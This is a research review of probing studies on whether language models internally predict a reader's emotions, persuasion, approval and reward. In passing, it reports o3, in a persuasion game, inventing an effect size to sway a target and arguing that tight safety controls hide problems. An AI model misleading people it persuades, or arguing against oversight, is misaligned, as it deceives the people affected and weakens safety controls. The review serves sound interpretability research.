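Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model represents the emotions of the two parties in a conversation separately. A model wrote dialogues between a person and an AI, each with a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited person and a melancholy AI. The researchers then calculated directions for each party's emotion twice, once on the person's turns and once on the AI's.

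The directions depended on who was speaking. The direction for the AI's emotion on the AI's turns was nearly the same as the direction for the person's emotion on the person's turns. The direction for the person's emotion on the AI's turns also matched the one for the AI's emotion on the person's turns. But the directions for the present speaker and the other speaker were nearly orthogonal, so a reading on one gives almost no information about the other. Replacing the two parties with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar directions. The model seems to have one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for whoever is not, with no special set for the user.

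While the assistant is speaking, the reader is the other speaker. The "other speaker" directions are therefore an obvious place to look for the reader's state. The random pairing of emotions is a real strength here, because the tone of the reply doesn't reveal what the person feels, and a direction for the person's emotion can't succeed just by detecting a warm reply. (The pairing may have been imperfect. Sofroniew and colleagues note that the model writing the dialogues may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a natural pair.)

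Unfortunately, these directions cannot tell S₀ from S₁. The prompt in the study's appendix gives the person one emotion for the whole dialogue, which runs for 6 to 10 exchanges. If the emotion is "nervous", the person is nervous before the first reply, after it, and after every later one. With e for the assigned emotion,

S₀ = S₁ = e

for every reply in the dialogue. A direction that captured only the person's present mood and a direction that captured only their future mood would fit these labels equally well, however many dialogues the researchers added. The prompt also asks for the emotion to be evident in each character's word choices, so the person's next message, U, expresses e as well. Pulling the three apart would take dialogues in which some replies change the person's emotion and others don't.

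The "other speaker" directions seem to contain the present speaker's reaction as well as the other speaker's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues compared each of them with all the "present speaker" directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. The closest matches often look like reactions. When the other speaker is angry, the nearest emotions for the present speaker are sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34) and docile (0.33). When the other speaker is nervous, the nearest are impatient, grumpy and irritated. Similarly, the model offered reassurance when steered with the direction for a frightened user.

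These similarities are modest, and not all of them make sense as reactions. When the other speaker is happy, the nearest matches are astonished, disgusted and horrified. More broadly, intense emotions in one speaker went with calmer ones in the other (r = −0.47 for arousal, the intensity of an emotion), while the pleasantness of the two speakers' emotions was essentially unrelated (r = 0.07). Sofroniew and colleagues caution that these relationships are purely geometric and that some may come from the generated dialogues.

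The reaction on the assistant's tokens is also the wrong one for S₁, because it is the assistant's reaction to the reader and so belongs with the planned reply. Since the model reuses the directions for any pair of speakers, the same directions on the user's tokens should partly represent the user's reaction to the assistant, which is much closer to S₁. But by then the reply is over and the user's message has begun, so a reading there would be hard to separate from the model's ordinary prediction of that message.

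### What the model is about to write

The reply's emotion correlates more strongly with activations at the colon before the reply (0.87) than with activations at the user's last token (0.59). These figures cover only the first 20 tokens of each reply, which are often enough to set the tone ("That's a rough situation, especially after 15 years") but not to determine how a long answer ends.

The three correlations from the eight prompts are odd. The readings at the user's token and the colon correlate at 0.11, and those at the colon and the reply correlate at 0.87. Given those two values, the correlation between the user's token and the reply can't exceed about 0.59, which is the reported value. Either the reply's emotion is almost perfectly a weighted sum of the readings at the two earlier tokens, or the figures come from different sets of measurements. The second explanation seems more likely,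 so it is best not to rely much on the precise numbers.

Comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after it was trained to be an assistant gives better evidence that readings at the colon reflect the coming reply, because both versions get the same user message but reply differently. One prompt told the model that it was the wisest AI the user had ever met and basically perfect. The earlier version replied that it was flattered, while the finished version said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. At the colon, the finished version had lower readings for "happy" and "excited" and higher readings for "vulnerable" and "uneasy". Across prompts, the differences between versions grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent the tone of the coming reply.

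Emotion is not the only property of a reply that researchers can read in advance. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on activations from the prompt to predict six properties of the whole reply:

| Property | What the probe had to predict |
| --- | --- |
| Length | Number of tokens in the reply |
| Reasoning steps | Number of steps in a maths solution |
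| Character | Which of four animals the model adds to a story |
| Answer | Which of five options it picks after explaining |
| Confidence | Whether the option it picks is correct |
| Factual consistency | Whether its verdict on a claim matches the truth |

Dong and colleagues tested four small open chat models and their base models. They excluded replies that gave away the animal or the answer at the start, so the probes couldn't succeed just by predicting the first word. The probes did clearly better than chance on the four classification tasks, and their predictions of length and steps correlated strongly with the real values in the chat models. Performance fell on new datasets but stayed above chance. Scores levelled off at between 8 and 32 hidden units, and probes this small are less likely to be memorising. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse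 than the probes.

Dong and colleagues call this planning, which slightly overstates the results. A predictor that saw only the prompt could also beat chance, since a story set by a pond makes a frog likely, and a question about the role of oceans calls for a longer answer than one about a date. The data also included replies cut off several tokens before the animal or answer appeared, and this partial text can contain hints. Those hints can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate test by position, accuracy was high at the start of the reply, dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the model uses this information when it writes.

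In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to explain its reasoning before answering, and trained a linear probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They used separate data to find a confidence threshold above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. When the probe's confidence passed that threshold, they took its prediction and skipped the explanation. Over 27 classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. So for many questions, the probe could predict the answer from the activations before the model had written any of its reasoning.

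The same method could predict whether the model would decline to answer. The probe made confident predictions for about 15% and 44% of cases on two question sets that included unanswerable questions, and for about 83% on a mixture of malicious and harmless requests. More than 90% of these confident predictions were correct. Low-confidence answers were much harder to predict, with confident predictions for only about 4% of cases. On one dataset, probes on the early tokens of the question did little better than guessing, and accuracy jumped near the end of the prompt. The probe failed to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May suggest that this takes knowledge the model doesn't have.

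Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, had more success with predicting correctness. They used open questions, partly because a model can get multiple-choice questions right by luck. They read the activations of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the end of each question. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for questions it went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong. This difference defines a direction, and a question's score is its position along it. They also had a proper text baseline, a classifier that learned to predict whether the chat model would answer correctly from an embedding of the question (a vector summarising its text, from a separate OpenAI model). Both methods learned from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The ranges below are AUROCs across the six models.

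| Test questions | Text baseline | Activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text baseline did better than the activations for five of the six models. On new kinds of question, the activations usually did much better, so they contain information that this baseline missed. Neither method worked well on maths word problems.

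What the direction represents is less clear. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" tended to score at the far negative end, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction could also be read as confidence. Among the birth-year questions that one model answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The direction may therefore track how well the model knows the subject of the question, not whether the particular answer it will give is correct.

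Researchers can probe a model's activations separately for the correct answer and for the answer the model is going to give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used two linear probes on the same model's activations, one for each target. The probe for the option the model would choose was often more than 90% accurate. The probe for the correct option was less accurate, but it was right more often than the model's own answers. The two signals diverged, and only the labels determined which one a probe found. A probe trained on labels of whether readers were pleased may not find a prediction of their reaction, because it can fit those labels fairly well by finding the planned reply.

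### Planned praise and pleased readers

The short story from earlier shows how well this can work. With the same probabilities as before, 63% of writers get praise and are pleased, 7% get praise and aren't, 6% get criticism and are pleased, and 24% get criticism and aren't. Suppose that the model has settled on praise or criticism by the last token before the reply, and that a probe there detects this choice perfectly and detects nothing else. Among the writers who end up pleased, 0.63 / 0.69 = 91% were going to be praised. Among the rest, 0.24 / 0.31 = 77% were going to be criticised. For a probe with only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of these two shares:

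(0.91 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.84

That is a respectable score for predicting a reader's reaction, from a probe that has found nothing about the reader.

The numbers are invented, but a reply's tone, length, probable correctness and whether it will be a refusal can all be read to some extent from the model's activations before the reply is written, and readers care about all of them. In the PRISM data, for instance, people's ratings correlated with the length of the reply, so a probe that detects only the planned length should predict those ratings a little. The problem is worse with a grader who rewards correct answers, because a direction for the model's confidence would then look like a prediction of the grader's verdict.

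The reader's present state and the planned reply also depend on each other. Someone who shares good news is already happy, gets a cheerful reply, and is probably still happy after reading it. Controlling for the user's mood wouldn't fully solve this, because the model adjusts its reply to the user in ways a single mood score would miss, as in the answer about flights to Hawaii.

Comparing readers who got the same kind of reply is more informative. Among writers who all received praise, the probe with an AUROC of 0.84 gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. A probe for S₁ would have to identify the one in ten of those writers who are still unhappy.

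## Probes for persuasion

Persuasion is a harder test for a probe because a persuader succeeds only by changing the reader's mind. Existing persuasion probes score well, but mostly around the point where the person or model being persuaded announces a decision.

### Finding the moment of persuasion

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained their probe at layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B on about 200 conversations written by GPT-4o, in which a persuader tries to convince a target and succeeds half the time. They then applied the probe after each turn of conversations from two existing collections.

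In DailyPersuasion, GPT-powered agents play both the persuader and the person being persuaded. The conversations typically last 10 turns and get straight to the argument. A GPT-4 model labelled the outcomes, and a manual check of 50 conversations agreed well with its labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80).

In PersuasionForGood, one person tries to convince another, the target, to donate to the charity Save the Children. The conversations average 20 turns, with small talk at the start and goodbyes at the end. The label is whether the target decided to donate. This is the better label for S₁ because it comes from the target.

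Most conversations in both collections are successes, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write more failures. The human test set of 401 conversations, 169 of them failures, is therefore partly artificial. They also chose layer 26 because late layers did best on DailyPersuasion, so the scores on that collection are probably a little too high.

The AUROC depended heavily on the turn:

| Collection | Turns | AUROC | What usually happens there |
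| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DailyPersuasion | Most of the conversation | Low | The target raises objections |
| DailyPersuasion | Second-last | 1.0 | The target is deciding |
| PersuasionForGood | 1–7 | Low and flat | Greetings, introducing the charity |
| PersuasionForGood | 8, 10 and 12 | Highest | The target says whether they will donate |
| PersuasionForGood | 16–19 | Low and flat | Practical details, goodbyes |

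The probe's perfect score on DailyPersuasion doesn't seem to come from a difference in writing style, even though GPT-4.1 wrote some of the failures and a different system wrote the successes. A probe that detected style should have separated the two groups from the first few turns, and this one didn't.

Jaipersaud and colleagues also prompted Llama-3.2-3B to judge whether the persuader had succeeded. The prompted model's best scores were nearly identical to the probe's and came at roughly the same turns. The probe is much faster if the activations are already available. The close match suggests that the probe recovers a judgement the model can also give in words when it reads the transcript.

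The study also probed for the persuader's rhetorical strategy (logic, emotion or credibility) and the target's personality. The strategy probe matched GPT-4.1-nano's labels more closely than prompted Llama did. Those labels are a weak standard, because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only modestly about strategies (kappa 0.33). No method was consistently best for personality.

### Recognising an answer already given

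In one conversation where the persuader fails, the persuasion probe scores a friendly goodbye as persuasion. The target asks sensible questions about the charity, then says "I just can't see doing that", and the probe's estimate drops sharply. The persuader tries once more, is refused again, and wishes the target a good day. When the target returns the wish, the estimate rises again, although the target hasn't changed their mind about donating.

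The same weakness may explain why the AUROC falls late in the human conversations. By turn 16, many targets have already said whether they will donate, so an estimate of their decision should be most accurate then. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that the extra text after the decision misleads the model. The signal seems to follow the subject of the current text, like the emotion readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

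Further tests suggest that the probe relies on the target's own words. Deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal raised its estimate of persuasion a lot, while deleting a word like "Ok" from an acceptance had a weaker effect. The probe also classified 91% of single utterances by DailyPersuasion targets correctly without the rest of the conversation, so it is largely detecting agreement in a sentence.

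In a test that comes closer to prediction, Jaipersaud and colleagues removed the last turn from DailyPersuasion conversations, and the probe's accuracy stayed at 95%. But the published scores for this test imply that over 90% of the conversations were successes, so always answering "persuaded" would do almost as well. Removing the last turn also doesn't always hide the target's answer. In one sample conversation, the target agrees on turn 10 and the persuader signs off on turn 11.

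In the human conversations, personality probe readings of low agreeableness or high neuroticism on turns 3 to 5 flagged a large share of the failures with few false alarms. Most targets announce a decision later than this, so the readings predict the outcome. The prediction probably comes from the target's present state, S₀. In one of the sample failures, for example, the target says on turn 4 that they can't afford to give anything. Readings of high agreeableness and low neuroticism did not identify the successes well.

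None of these results could show a persuader predicting the effect of its own words, because the probed model wasn't the persuader. GPT models or people wrote the conversations, and Llama-3.2-3B only read them. Jaipersaud and colleagues acknowledge this and expect probes to be most useful on the model doing the persuading. (Researchers have also studied how persuasive text changes a model's own answers, as Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) did in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, but there the model is the target.)

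### Stopping before the answer

A forward-looking persuasion probe would read the persuader's own activations at the last token of its message, before the target has replied. Its label would come from what the target believes or does afterwards. Write hₜ for the activation at that token and x₁ … xₜ for the conversation so far, including the message. The quantity of interest is

gain = AUROC(probe on hₜ) − AUROC(text baseline on x₁ … xₜ)

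measured on people who contributed nothing to the training data and who started from similar positions.

Even when a conversation is cut just before the target's answer, the earlier turns can contain clues to it. In one DailyPersuasion conversation, Sam would rather play video games than volunteer at a food bank. On turn 10, he says that he might try it but makes no promises. On turn 11, the persuader suggests just one or two weekends, and on turn 12, Sam agrees. Anyone who read up to turn 11 could have guessed that he would. The text baseline therefore needs the target's earlier messages as well as the persuader's last one.

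Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, offer a simple baseline for the persuader's side. Their program scores a text on 55 features, such as statistics, hedging, urgency and acknowledgement of opposing views, using word lists and fixed rules. For most features, the score is

1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 tokens. Two matches give 0.63, and further matches add less and less. Linear models using these features could predict outcomes to some extent on four datasets, in which the outcomes ranged from judgements of which argument is more convincing to measured changes in attitude. The features include no estimate of what a particular reader believes, so a probe with the same accuracy could be detecting rhetoric.

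Beating a word-counting program would still be a modest achievement, because the probe might simply benefit from the language model's better representation of the text. A separate language model trained on the same conversations and labels would be a tougher baseline. No baseline is conclusive, because the persuader computes its activations from the text, so a perfect text predictor would always do at least as well as the probe. A positive result only rules out explanations based on what the chosen baseline can detect.

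Labels are the other difficulty, since frequent questions would disrupt the conversation. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, get around this with a simulated target, a copy of Qwen3-14B with a hidden psychological profile. After each of the target's replies, they copy the conversation, ask the target a yes-or-no question in the copy, read the probabilities of the two answers, and throw the copy away. The persuader never sees any of this. For question k at turn t, the score is

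sₜ,ₖ = p(yes) − p(no)

The overall belief Bₜ is an average over three questions, and the persuader's reward for the turn is (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2. A persuader trained with this reward and a reward for the final outcome won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The best comparison model, trained without the turn-by-turn reward, did so in 35.8%.

The private answers would make useful labels, because politeness in the conversation needn't affect them. The measured belief also fell on at least 15% of turns for every persuader tested, so a probe couldn't succeed by predicting a steady rise.

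The method needs a few changes to measure S₁ at the end of a message. Liu and colleagues ask their questions after the target has replied, so the answers may partly reflect the reply. Asking them beforehand would avoid this. Only one of the three questions is about the target's own openness to the proposal. The other two, about whether the persuader understands the target's worries and uses effective strategies, are closer to judgements of the message.

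Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model from the same family as the target, as the persuader, but did not probe its activations. Such a probe could pick up how much an argument would sway the persuader itself, which might predict the target's answer only because the two models are alike. Even a good result would need to be confirmed with human readers.

### A target whose mind is hidden

Language models are persuasive, but that may not be enough to infer, without a probe, that they have some model of the reader. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game, MindGames, that can test this inference. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others do in terms of what they believe and want.

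In the game, a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three attributes, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and prefers the proposal with the highest total:

V(p) = Σₐ vₐ · u(p, a)

Here vₐ is +1 if the target likes attribute a, −1 if the target dislikes it and 0 if the target doesn't care about it. The effect of proposal p on attribute a is u(p, a), which is also coded as +1, −1 or 0. Effects that the target doesn't know about count as 0.

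The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them at first. The numbers are set so that the target initially prefers, say, proposal C. If it learns two particular facts, it switches to A, which is what the persuader wants. If it learns everything, it chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the right facts and withhold others.

The target in the first version is a bot that follows this rule exactly. It answers questions about what it knows and likes but never volunteers anything, and rhetoric has no effect on it. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader sees the bot's knowledge and preferences from the start and can win with a single message, while in the "hidden" condition the persuader has to ask the bot about them.

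Guessing rarely works. Suppose that a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some. To win, it must hit both helpful facts and avoid both harmful ones, which happens with probability

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts. The bracketed term is the chance that both helpful facts turn up among the remaining seven. The product is largest at n = 6, where it's 7.5%.

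In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the game with the April 2025 version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. When the bot's mind was revealed, o3 won 65% of games and people won 22%. When it was hidden, o3 won 6%, no better than guessing, and people won 29%.

The transcripts help explain the difference. When the bot's mind was hidden, people asked about its knowledge or preferences an average of 6.1 times per game and revealed 2.5 facts. The model asked 4.7 times and revealed 5.3 facts. In one game, o3 spent its first three messages advertising a proposal that would speed up AI development and increase public trust. When o3 then asked about the bot's preferences, the bot said it disliked both effects. o3 responded that the proposal's effect on safety was about three times as large as the others.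 The bot ignored this claim, as effects in the game have no sizes.

### Persuading people

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people. In Experiment 2, the targets role-played assigned preferences and received a bonus for choosing well by them. In Experiment 3, the targets acted on their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

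| Target | Persuader | Mind hidden | Mind revealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People in assigned roles | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People in assigned roles | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |

Against human targets, o3 no longer trailed human persuaders when the target's mind was hidden. It led 51% to 34% and 43% to 37% in that condition, but only its leads with the mind revealed were statistically significant.

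The samples are small, especially in Experiment 3, where the 94% is 17 wins out of 18 games. The researchers excluded 65 other games because the target's first choice didn't fit the preferences inferred from the survey. When they relaxed the exclusions, o3 still beat human persuaders in the revealed condition, but the gap between its hidden and revealed scores was no longer significant. Experiment 3 also measured a choice between invented proposals right after the chat, so it provides little evidence about lasting beliefs.

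o3 persuaded people mostly without asking about their knowledge or preferences, which were hidden from it. In Experiment 2, it asked about them an average of 0.4 times per game and revealed 4.4 facts. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. With the bot as the target, o3 would have won only 2% of those games instead of 51%, and human persuaders would have won 2% instead of 34%.

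The human targets almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its first choice, while a person could go along with the persuader without losing anything. People could also volunteer information. In Experiment 3, persuaders could change what the targets cared about as well as what they knew. One of o3's arguments was that tight safety controls often hide problems.

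These results are good evidence that persuasive success doesn't establish that a persuader has a detailed model of the reader, since a persuader can succeed by giving a cooperative listener many plausible facts. The results don't show that o3 lacked such a model when it talked to people, because it could have inferred something about them without saying so. *ToMAP* (2025), which trains persuaders to model their opponents, distinguishes asking someone about their views from inferring those views from the conversation. The bot is an extreme case in which only asking works reliably.

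### Causal and associative theory of mind

Moore and colleagues explain their results with two kinds of theory of mind. An agent with causal theory of mind understands beliefs and desires as causes of what people do, while one with associative theory of mind has learned which cues tend to go with which behaviour. In the standard example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves before someone moves it to a box. An agent can predict that she'll look in the basket just by having learned that people look for things where they last saw them. An agent that understands the cause also knows that telling her the marble has moved would change where she looks.

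Planning theory of mind means using causal understanding to plan such an intervention. In the hidden condition, a persuader has to notice what it doesn't know about the target, find out, and work out how each fact would change the target's choice. Moore and colleagues conclude that people can do this and that there is no evidence that o3 can. They suggest that o3 relies on associations, which work when the target's mental states are revealed or when familiar arguments happen to appeal to the target.

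Either kind could produce a prediction of S₁, but their predictions would differ for unusual readers. A target in the game may dislike academic achievement or public trust, and a prediction based on associations learned from ordinary conversations would then be wrong. Testing a probe only on typical readers wouldn't show which kind produced the prediction.

Moore and colleagues note that o3's failure could also come from limits in multi-step planning, working memory or keeping track of who knows what. The bot's unhelpful manner may have put o3 at a disadvantage, and the model that classified messages as questions or disclosures made some errors.

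The 2025 study gives some support to the planning explanation. It tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, which won about 20% of games in which the target's mind was hidden. After it saw an example of a perfect game, it won 60%. When each turn required an explicit choice between asking and disclosing, it won 80%, about as often as when the target's mind was revealed. Each variant had only 20 games, and they predate o3. Still, the results suggest that o1-preview had a usable model of the target, since it could use the information well but usually didn't ask for it on its own.

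In that study, Moore and colleagues reply that knowing to ask is part of theory of mind, because it requires some idea of what the other person might know or want. That seems right, but it matters less for predicting a reader's reaction, because a model could predict the reactions of a reader it knows a lot about and still fail to ask a stranger questions.

o3's 65% in the revealed condition is the best evidence here for something like a prediction of S₁. To win, a persuader has to find facts that would change the target's preference in the right direction, given what the target already knows and likes. Doing this reliably requires at least an implicit estimate of the target's state after the message.

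### Later models and a possible probe

There appear to be no published MindGames results for models newer than o3. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of later models. It gave six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a set of beliefs to produce in simulated characters. The models had to control what each character saw by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, and couldn't argue with them. To make a character believe that a coffee machine is still in the kitchen, for example, a model could let them see it there and move it after they leave.

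GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its results varied more between settings than theirs did. The comparison is rough because the people used a click-and-drag interface. All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one.

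This is evidence that by 2025 some models could plan several steps ahead to produce a particular belief, and it counts against the idea that models are generally unable to plan around what others know. It doesn't overturn o3's result in the hidden-mind condition, because the characters here have no secret preferences and their beliefs follow from events that the model itself arranges. That makes the task closer to the revealed condition, where o3 already did well.

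Both games could also supply labels for a probe, because fixed rules determine what the target or character believes after every step. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, won around 70% of MindGames in the revealed condition. Its weights are open, so researchers could read its activations at the end of each message and test whether they encode the proposal the bot now prefers.

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it sends a message, and that text may include a prediction of what the target will choose. The models without written reasoning, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, won at most 20% of revealed games, which suggests that winning depends largely on the written reasoning. The text baseline would have to include that reasoning, because otherwise the probe might only recover a prediction that the model had already written down.

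## Probes for approval and reward

A persuader learns whether an argument worked from the target's answer, but in reinforcement learning a model's reply is often scored by a grader who never writes back. Scores can therefore help separate a prediction of the reader's reaction from a prediction of the reader's next message. However, a model can also predict a good score by recognising that a reply is good, without predicting what the grader will think. Most of the published evidence fits this explanation at least as well.

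### Four kinds of approval

"Approval" can mean at least four things, and they can all differ for the same reply. Suppose the model praises the short story.

| Kind of approval | In the example | Where a label could come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's satisfaction | The writer is delighted | Asking the writer |
| A rater's score | An editor gives the reply 2 out of 5 for flattery | The rating records |
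| A reward function's output | A program returns 0.8 | Running the program |
| The model's own evaluation | The model gives its own reply 3 out of 5 | Asking the model, or watching what it chooses |

The writer's satisfaction and the editor's score reflect the S₁ of two different readers. A reward function may not reflect any reader's S₁, even if developers fitted it to people's judgements. The model's own evaluation is a fact about the model and may not match anyone else's.

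*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) distinguishes the unknown true reward, which people's preferences are assumed to reflect, from the reward model's output, which training maximises. If a reward model trained on people's judgements overrates flattery, a chat model gains more from predicting the reward model's output than from predicting how those people would judge a reply.

### What reinforcement learning gives a model reason to represent

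In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually compare two replies to the same prompt instead of giving each a score, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers then train a reward model to predict which reply the raters preferred. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the usual construction, which takes a language model and replaces its final, word-predicting layer with a single row of weights φ:

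R(c, r) = φ · e(c, r)

P(raters prefer r₁ to r₂) = σ(R(c, r₁) − R(c, r₂))

Here e(c, r) is the model's last vector for context c and reply r, and σ turns any number into a probability. This works like an approval probe, except that training also adjusts the underlying language model. A reward model's activations are therefore trained to encode the raters' verdicts. It is much less clear whether the activations of the chat model, which writes the replies, also encode those verdicts.

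Developers train the chat model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. If this training worked perfectly, the result would satisfy

log [π(r | c) / π₀(r | c)] = (R(c, r) − V(c)) / β

where π₀ and π are the probabilities of the reply before and after training, β sets the strength of the penalty, and V(c) is a kind of average of the rewards available in that context. Say praise and criticism of the story were equally likely at first, and praise now has probability 0.7. The rewards for the two must then differ by β · log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85β. The chat model's own probabilities would reveal which reply the reward function favours and by how much, without anyone writing a next message.

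V(c) cancels in that comparison. If the reward function gave every reply to this writer 5 extra points, the ideal model would behave exactly as before. So training encourages the model to encode which of two replies would score higher much more than how high the score will be. That encoding could be just a greater tendency to write praise, with nothing in the activations that represents a score.

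### Expecting a correct answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) use a similar equation in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* to motivate a search for expected reward in activations, though they are clear that the equation proves nothing. Their reward is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They trained a small nonlinear probe to estimate the expected reward throughout a solution. Its AUROC was moderate at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and mostly stayed above 0.8 at the end of the reply. Less than 1% of each vector's coordinates were enough for the estimate, and Xu and colleagues call these coordinates value neurons.

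They then set the top 1% of these coordinates to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on a maths benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers. When they set random coordinates to zero instead, accuracy averaged 74.6%. Factual recall barely changed in the one layer where they tested it. Xu and colleagues warn, however, that value neurons overlap with coordinates that have unusually large values, and that removing those might simply break the computation.

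A second set of coordinates tracks changes in expected reward from one paragraph to the next. Leaving out a discount factor, the quantity is

δₜ = V̂(t) − V̂(t − 1)

where V̂(t) is the share of correct answers when the model finishes the solution many times from paragraph t. A forecast of the writer's reaction should move in the same way. In the short-story example, the forecast starts at 0.69 and reaches 0.9 once the model has finished its praise, so the steps should add up to +0.21.

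But a maths checker has no S₁ to forecast, and the value neurons could simply encode the model's confidence in its answer. The neurons also appear in ordinary instruction-tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they don't seem to depend on reinforcement learning with a checker.

### Reading people's scores

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to find approval itself. The researchers trained three tiny models, of 70 to 160 million parameters, to write positive film reviews. The reward for a review was the total sentiment of its words, based on a lexicon in which people had rated words from −4 to +4. The researchers then passed the models' activations through sparse autoencoders, used the results to estimate how strongly each word should be rewarded, and compared the estimates with the lexicon.

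The agreement was poor. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.02 and 0.09, and only the highest value was statistically significant. The probes got the sign right for 76 to 92% of words, so they could usually tell good words from bad ones, but they recovered very little of the actual reward.

The same study has a much stronger result on whole texts, with accuracy of at least 99.8%. The models in this test had learned from pairs of better and worse replies, some of them from HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset of human preferences. The probe had to distinguish positive from negative rewrites of texts, such as less harmful from more harmful ones. Its labels came from distances between activations, with a plus sign for the positive rewrite and a minus sign for the negative one. A probe could tell the two kinds of rewrite apart perfectly just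 by recognising harmful text.

Real human choices are much harder to predict from activations. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) gave a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter model pairs of replies from HH-RLHF and probed for the one a person had preferred. A linear probe was right 61.5% of the time and a small nonlinear network 64.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Picking the longer reply was less accurate than either. Earlier versions of the paper included evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. Kirin has withdrawn that evidence and now leaves open whether the model does this or represents each reply separately.

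Essay scores are easier to read from activations. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied 25 base models with up to 10 billion parameters, all pretrained but not trained as assistants. The texts were 75 human-scored answers from an English writing test for college students in Taiwan. The researchers put each answer in a grading prompt and applied a linear probe to the model's activations at the last token, where the model would write its score. They predicted each answer's human score with a probe fitted on the other answers to the same type of task.

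| Task | Answers | Average R² at the best layer | Models above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers | 21 | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Emails giving an opinion | 24 | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essays | 30 | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

The R² values are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of 16 to 42 layers. The last column corrects for this choice and compares each probe with 1,000 probes fitted to shuffled scores. It shows that the results for the two longer tasks are unlikely to be due to chance.

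These models were never trained with reinforcement learning on anyone's scores. Their pretraining data may have included many graded essays, but a simpler explanation is that they represent grammar, vocabulary and relevance well enough for a probe to combine them into a score. If so, the model only had to represent the essay, and the probe learned from the scores what the raters value.

Huang and colleagues also had a language model damage good answers in one respect, such as grammar, and steered the 25 models while they graded the results. Adding the "grammar" direction raised a model's score for an answer with damaged grammar, but adding the "vocabulary" direction raised it nearly as much. Overall, the matching direction raised scores by only 0.007 points more than the others did, less than 2% of its effect. The models seem to have one general control for how good they judge an answer to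 be. Human raters also let their overall impression influence their scores for separate criteria, but the study can't show whether the models were reproducing that habit, because the 75 answers had only overall scores.

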